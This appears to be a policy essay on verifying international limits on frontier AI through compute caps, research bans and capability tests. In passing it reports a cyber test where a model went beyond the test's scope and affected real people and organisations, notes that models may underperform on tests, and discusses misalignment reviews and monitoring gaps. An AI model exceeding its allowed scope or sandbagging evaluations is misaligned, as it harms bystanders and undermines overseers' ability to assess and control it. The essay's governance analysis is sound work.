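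This matters less when regulators use compute to select models for review than when a treaty uses it to cap training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that regulators should use compute only to select models for closer review, and should update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. If a threshold misses a dangerous model, regulators can still add that model to the review list, but under a treaty that caps training compute, the same model would be legal as long as it stayed below the cap.

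### What happens to a fixed cap

If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a cap that starts at 10²⁵ operations has to fall to a sixth of its value every year to hold capability steady:

cap after t years = 10²⁵ ÷ 6ᵗ

The next table shows how this would affect inspections, assuming the same chips as before and about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
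|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in operations | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Chips that reach the cap in 100 days | 2,900 | 480 | 80 |
| Power for those chips | 3.5 MW | 0.6 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Time for one pod of 128 chips to reach the cap | 6 years | 1 year | 9 weeks |
| Share of a 10,000-chip site's yearly capacity that inspectors must verify | 92% | 98.7% | 99.8% |

After two years, slow links between pods no longer prevent a violation, because a single pod can complete the forbidden run. Compute accounting would have to be almost perfect. The random check of 60 serial numbers, which was very likely to reveal 500 missing chips, has only a 38 per cent chance of revealing 80. Inspectors would need to check about 370 serial numbers to bring that chance back to 95 per cent.

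The number of sites to watch grows as well. Suppose that 50 sites are big enough to matter at the start, and that there are twice as many sites of at least half that size, and so on. Inspectors would then have to watch 300 sites after one year and 1,800 after two, even if nobody bought another chip. (The 50 is close to the favourable case that Scher and Thiergart describe, in which watching the world's 50 largest data centres would be enough. They expect to need many more.)

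A state could also split a run across small sites. To use 100,000 H100s, for example, it could put 5,000 at each of 20 sites. Scher and Thiergart think a government set on cheating would pay 30 per cent more for the run if it had to.

The sixfold rate is uncertain. At the older threefold estimate that Scher and Thiergart use, the table's last column describes the situation after a little more than three years instead of two. This gives inspectors more time, but the trend is the same.

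Regulators also have a reason to raise thresholds. As developers buy more chips, a fixed threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it makes sense if regulators want to watch only the few most advanced models at any time, but they have to lower it if they want to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability.

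### Falling caps and limits on the total number of chips

A treaty could lower the cap on a schedule, but negotiators would have to choose the rate. If the schedule was based on sixfold progress a year and the true rate was threefold, the cap after two years would be four times too strict. If the true rate was twentyfold, the cap would be about eleven times too loose. Twentyfold is the highest of the three figures that Ho and colleagues found for families of Llama models. Negotiators could assume the fastest plausible progress, much as attribution counted every missile as carrying its full load, but that would outlaw a lot of harmless work. A cap low enough for 80 chips to reach would also bring inspectors into universities and ordinary companies.

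A limit on the total number of chips avoids some of this. Inspectors would focus on factories and sales and have less need to know what each chip was doing. But the treaty would have to count the chips' total performance instead of their number, because new chips do more than old ones.

A global ceiling on AI computing power wouldn't necessarily limit the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that these developers together probably use less than half of the world's total. If that total were frozen, they could still rent or buy chips from everyone else, and one company could more than double its share. The treaty would also need ceilings for individual developers, as the CFE Treaty had for individual states.

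Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computation can last indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Rules on making and buying chips, and perhaps on experiments that use a lot of computation, could allow more time for this, but they would place a heavy burden on everyone who uses the chips for something else.

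### Limiting research

If better algorithms erode the cap, a treaty could restrict the research that produces them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments might verify compliance with such a restriction, using a draft agreement that combines it with controls on chips. The paper leaves open the question of what research to ban, which may be harder.

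Much of this research needs very little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed no more than the equivalent of eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight of the chips in the earlier example would perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of eight chips in the world.

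People are easier to find than eight chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Making the work illegal would scare off most of them and their investors, and Scher's admittedly speculative guess is that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban. The best ones against secret projects are whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Rewards could encourage whistleblowers. The American financial regulator's programme pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also interview researchers, and inspectors could search suspect sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives members the right to demand such searches, but none has used it.

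Known AI companies would face closer monitoring. Inspectors could work there full-time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations. Scher considers whistleblowing, interviews, intelligence and signed statements from employees straightforward to introduce. Methods for checking what chips are doing still need a lot of research.

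One of the more useful ideas is to look for the results of secret research rather than the research itself. A group with a few hidden chips might discover a better training method, but would want a large data centre to get the most from it. If inspectors reviewed every training run in the large data centres and stopped those that used unfamiliar methods, the discovery would be much less useful. It would still have some value, because hidden chips can do more on their own as efficiency rises.

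AI that can do research weakens the whole scheme. A secret project would no longer need to recruit people who might reveal it, and the hidden chips that ran its models could also run the experiments those models devised. This is why Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder limit for companies that agree to slow down. Each company would keep its chips but devote fewer of them to making its models more capable. In their illustration, the share of computation that goes to such research falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. The company would log and classify every job, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also recommends that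 companies publish how they divide their computing power.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not work against companies with a strong motive to cheat. A company could rent chips elsewhere, or label capabilities research as safety research. They think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computation, a company that reported 20 per cent might be using 26, which is still far below 66. The same error would defeat a cap on single training runs, because 6 per cent of a large company's chips could complete many forbidden runs.

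### When the limits should end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how states could exit such an agreement. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute, and asks when they should raise the cap. Earlier treaties offer little help with this question. Those Finke surveyed, including START, the ABM Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, set out how a dissatisfied state could leave, but none named conditions that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose.

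A good condition for lifting the limits would track the danger, be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom and have a precedent. Finke found none that did all four. An expiry date is easy to verify but is unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A run of years without serious AI accidents might only show that the limits were working, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict.

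Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A state could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took roughly four months, so the notice period matches the time a newcomer would need to build one.

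Finke accepts that models would keep improving under a fixed cap, but five years is a long time to keep one in place. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a training run at the cap after five years would be equivalent to one using nearly 7,800 times as much computation at the start. Even at threefold a year, the factor would be 243. Gains in efficiency would have loosened the limits long before the new organisation decided whether that was safe. By then, a newcomer might not need a huge data centre either, and could be ready in less than four months. Finke's timetable makes more sense if the cap falls or if limits on research slow progress considerably.

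### Whether compute limits still bind

There is a reasonable case that chips will go on limiting AI even as algorithms improve. Researchers need chips to find better algorithms, so a limit on chips may also slow gains in efficiency. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this using METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, both the time horizon and the computation used for AI grew at steady rates. In the model, spending on computation also drives better algorithms, and growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in computation, so if computation grew half as fast, the time horizon would too.

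The result depends on the model's assumption that software alone cannot cause runaway progress, the outcome that worries many supporters of a treaty. The model's data also end before 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster.

Other evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Scher cites developers who say that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important improvements help mainly in large training runs, which also suggests that large tests are needed. A secret laboratory with 80 chips could make discoveries but would have trouble knowing which ones would work at scale.

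The number of chips a state has still limits how many agents it can run. At the rate in the previous section, 80 chips could run about 950 agents based on the 170-billion-weight model. A more efficient model would probably be smaller, so the true number might be several thousand. That many agents could serve as a useful research staff but could not replace a country's workforce.

The case against compute limits is strongest for caps on single training runs. When the EU drafted its AI law, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Regulators often leave distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training out of the total, though these now matter much more. Counting them would help, but the developer of a distilled model may not know how much computation went into the model it was distilled from.

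backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure bad news for any plan that relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to train an advanced model. One such plan would even let developers publish their algorithms, on the assumption that nobody could use them undetected. That assumption becomes weaker each time a frontier model takes less computation than outsiders thought. Some dangers also require very few chips. Baker and colleagues confine most of their methods to activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, and acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous on a much smaller scale. A single copy that helped someone design a pathogen would use fewer chips than the margin of error in the count.

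## Limiting AI by testing the models

A treaty could limit what a model can do, regardless of how many chips or operations its developer used. Each model would undergo a capability evaluation, which tests what it can do, including with tools and expert prompting. If the result exceeded an agreed threshold, the developer would have to stop, wait or add safeguards. In the simple equation C = N × q, this limits q directly. The older treaties seldom tried that, because one state could rarely measure the quality of another's weapons well enough.

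AI companies already make promises of this kind. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that funds AI safety research, calls them if-then commitments, meaning that if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will take certain precautions. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on such a promise, because the precautions apply only once a model reaches the threshold. But these promises depend on the tests, and Open Philanthropy thinks capability evaluations are not on track to do what governments and companies expect of them.

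### What the rule has to fix

Open Philanthropy uses the word "evaluation" for the whole process of measuring a model, including the tasks, the test conditions and the grading. A rule that fixed only the tasks would leave the tester free to choose the conditions and the grading. The same model can do much better on the same tasks if the tester lets it search the web or work for an hour instead of a minute. A developer who has to stay below a threshold would benefit from a short test with few tools.

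The tasks also have to resemble the dangerous activity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a threat simulation for biological weapons in which novices carry out a harmless version of the main steps. Some have access to a model and some do not, and the difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. A simulation is more convincing than a written quiz, but it is slow and needs many people. If 10 per cent of novices succeed without the model and 20 per cent with it, testers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

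Chance can decide the result when a model's ability is close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 per cent and a model's true success rate is 55 per cent. On a random set of 100 tasks, it still has about an 18 per cent chance of scoring 50 or less and passing. With 400 tasks, the chance of passing is under 3 per cent. If the developer may take the 100-task test five times with new tasks and submit the lowest score, the chance of passing rises to about 64 per cent, so the rule also has to set how many attempts count.

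A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows how much test conditions matter. AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. With only five runs, AISI would have had about a 31 per cent chance of missing this behaviour entirely.

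AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This makes the tests safer, but they may understate what a model can do when a user connects it to the internet. Scores from before and after the change are also hard to compare. Testers under a treaty would also have to decide whether to allow internet access, and their decision would affect which models were legal.

A model may also perform below its ability on a test, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

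### One model, four changes

Suppose a treaty forbids the use of any model that completes more than half of 100 agreed research tasks. A developer tests the model with 170 billion weights from the earlier examples, giving it one attempt at each task and no tools. The model never succeeds at 50 of the tasks and has a 40 per cent chance at each of the others, so it completes about 20. (The success rates are invented.)

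The developer then runs a new round of post-training, which raises the 40 per cent chance to 52 per cent. The model now completes about 26 tasks. Its weights have changed and so has their hash, so an inspector who compares hashes knows to ask for a new test, which the model passes.

Next, the developer raises the inference budget so that the model makes four attempts at each task, and a program picks out a correct answer if there is one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success at each of the 50 possible tasks becomes

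1 − 0.48⁴ ≈ 94.7 per cent

and the model completes about 47.

The developer then gives the model tools for running programs and looking things up. Twenty of the impossible tasks were impossible only because the model lacked these tools. It now does as well on these 20 as on the first 50, and the total rises to about 66.

The last 30 tasks are too long for one agent. The developer writes a program that splits each task into five parts and gives each part to a different agent, which makes up to four attempts. Each part has a 0.947 chance of success within those attempts, so the chance that all five succeed is 0.947⁵, or about 76 per cent, and the agents complete about 23 of the 30 tasks.

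| | Tasks completed | New hash of the weights? | Most attempts on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | – | 1 |
| New post-training | 26 | Yes | 1 |
| Larger inference budget | 47 | No | 4 |
| Tools | 66 | No | 4 |
| Team of agents | 89 | No | 20 |

An inspector checking the hash would notice only one of the four changes, which added six points. The other three together added 63 points and took the model well over the limit. They would also be hard to detect from chip use. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about nine seconds on one chip, so even the 20 attempts at a long task take less than three minutes.

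In practice, repeated attempts would add less, because they are not fully independent. The effect of each change also depends on the others. If the developer had added the tools before raising the inference budget, the tools would have raised the total from 26 to about 36, a gain of 10 instead of 19. Negotiators therefore couldn't account for tools by adding a fixed allowance to every score.

### When to test again

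A rule that requires a new test only when the weights change would miss most of the improvement in the example. Requiring a test after every change would catch it, but developers adjust the software around their models all the time, and a proper test can take weeks. A rule could instead require tests only after significant changes, but if "significant" means two points, a developer could make 30 changes worth one point each and never test again. It would be better to apply the threshold to the sum of all changes since the last test.

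Another approach would follow the UN's rule for car software, which ties approval to identified software. An inspector could approve a model with a particular combination of weights, inference budget, tools and number of agents. The developer would need a new test before changing the weights, adding tools, or increasing the inference budget or number of agents. This works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers. It is much harder to apply to an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded it can add tools, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

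Testers could instead give the model every advantage from the start. In the example, if they had allowed the original model four attempts, tools and a team of agents, it would have completed about 76 tasks and failed the test immediately. The INF Treaty's rule for cruise missiles was similar, counting the range a missile could reach. A test with one attempt and no tools is closer to the treaty's rule for ballistic missiles, which counted only the range a missile had actually reached.

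Unlike the fuel in a missile's tank, a model's tools keep improving after the test, so even a generous test result should expire, perhaps after a few months. Negotiators could also set the threshold low enough to leave a margin. To keep the fully equipped model in the example below 50 tasks, they would have to forbid any model that completed more than about 12 without help. That would outlaw many models whose owners never meant to add anything to them.

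### Proposals from the companies

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone, according to a summary by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Loss has practical advantages over a score on research tasks because it is a single number that doesn't depend on tools or prompting.

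Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a limit based on loss would need other measures too, because loss doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining. In the example, it would have stayed the same through all four changes.

Kaplan also published losses and general capability scores for Anthropic's own models since 2023. The charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A rule that required tests only before release would not have applied to these three, even though a company can use a model for its own research as soon as it is trained.

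Anthropic said that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued from these figures that rules should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

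Anthropic supported a threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point in California's law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently. Outsiders can't check that, since the companies generally keep their compute figures secret. Still, using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, as the proposal does, is sensible.

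### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first called for slower AI progress in September 2026, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that work on the risks could not otherwise keep up. A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

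The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that the government would have the authority to block training or releases. An advantage of a wait is that it limits the number of model generations per year, even if AI does the research almost instantly. If every generation has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most about four a year, or about six with a 60-day wait.

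A required wait between generations of models doesn't limit how much better each generation is. The rule also has to define what counts as a new, much stronger model, so it depends on the same tests as any other capability limit. If the definition is weak, a company could avoid the wait by giving last month's model more tools and more compute for inference.

Inspectors would need a way to check that nobody was using the new model early. Dean and Larsen suggest that their audited records of computing work could help. Those records can show which model each job used, so an auditor could look for research jobs that ran the new model during the waiting period. A dishonest company might mislabel the jobs, but it would have to do so for months and hide them from many employees.

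OpenAI's leaders asked for something similar on the day Amodei's second essay appeared. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but no new law had followed by early December. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks.

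### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that because the costs are fixed, large laboratories can absorb them, especially when they sell a single family of models, but businesses that build many small custom models could not.

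Assessment costs do fall more heavily on small companies. To use invented figures, a $5 million assessment would take 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 10 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Legislators can reduce this burden by exempting small developers, as California does for some duties. But such exemptions carry a risk, because a small model can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download it and remove its safeguards.

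Others object to the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A rule that slows everyone could benefit the leading company, and Karpf notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei's November essay partly answers this by asking for legislation that would also bind Anthropic. Amodei also says, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz supports both points but considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so Amodei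 faces criticism from people who want much stricter rules as well as from Sacks.

The charge of regulatory capture would be more serious if the leading companies also wrote the tests. Governments will be tempted to let them, because the companies know more about their models than anyone else does.

### What outside testers have found

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's own assessments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the company's claim that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

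The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but they attributed this less to the company's safeguards and alignment training than to the models not being capable enough to do such harm. Those limits on capability will offer less assurance as the models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

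The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during that process. So the review is good evidence of how convincing Anthropic's case was to informed outsiders, but it was not an independent test of the models.

METR had much more access for its next reviews, published on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the danger that AI would speed up its own development. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is supposed to prompt action before the danger arrives.

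If a company and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, two hostile governments certainly can. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. A company may have good reason to correct a poor threshold, but a treaty could not leave one side free to do this alone. The parties would have to agree on changes through something like the CFE Treaty's committee.

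The greater access also led to more secrecy about the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether the redactions mattered. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

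### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between how well evaluators understand a company's systems and how well the company does. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but cannot veto this team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

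Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

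Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) made this objection a month before the announcement and added that METR has too few staff. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

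The loss of the veto was an improvement, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority. A law like the one Amodei proposes could answer it if it gave evaluators a right of access that a company could not take away. Finding enough independent evaluators would take longer, because experts on frontier models tend to have worked with the companies that make them.

Access alone also does not make results comparable. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat. If METR measures one company's models and another evaluator measures a rival's under different conditions, it may be hard to tell from the scores which model is more capable.

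### Tests that a rival state could rely on

The AISI test is a useful precedent because a British government body tested an American company's model, but the two countries are allies and the company cooperated. A Chinese institute testing the same model would learn how well the model could attack computer networks, and American officials would worry about what else the institute learned. Chinese officials would have the same worry about American testers.

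The two sides would first have to agree on the tasks without giving them away. Each could write half of them and commit to its half with a hash before the test. This wouldn't be enough for the most dangerous subjects, since a realistic test on biological weapons could teach the other side something. They might have to use harmless substitutes for those subjects and accept a less accurate measurement.

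Neither government would hand over the weights of its best models, so the test would have to run in a guarded data centre on the owner's territory, preferably on computers that both sides had examined. Foreign testers who saw only the final score could not judge whether the model had received suitable tools and enough time. But if they could read everything the model wrote, they might learn a good deal about how to build one. Anthropic redacted this kind of information from METR's assessment. A possible compromise is to let the testers choose the tools and the inference budget, then read a small random sample of the answers.

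Testers would need evidence that the model in use is the one they tested. A hash and attestation could help show that the weights are the same, but the agreement would also have to cover the model's tools, the inference budget and the number of agents. Counting the chips at each site would at least put an upper bound on how many agents could run there.

The hardest problem with limiting AI through tests is that models can be kept secret. Tests cover only the models that owners present, so a government could present a weak model while its armed forces used a strong one. An agreement on tests would therefore still need the same searches for hidden data centres and secret projects as a limit on chips.

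Even with declared models, breakout can be faster than detection. A thorough test may take weeks, while a developer can raise an inference budget in minutes. The parties could set thresholds well below the level they feared, which would leave time to react but would also restrict useful models that posed little danger. The margin they accepted would depend on how much they trusted each other, as it did in the 1963 argument over test ban inspections.

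The United States and China have not come close to such an agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel and wants more coordination with China on safety, but he wants to keep the restrictions on chip exports. China may find it hard to separate safety coordination from those restrictions. A capability limit would also look less fair to the country that is behind, because it could preserve the leader's advantage.

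Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.
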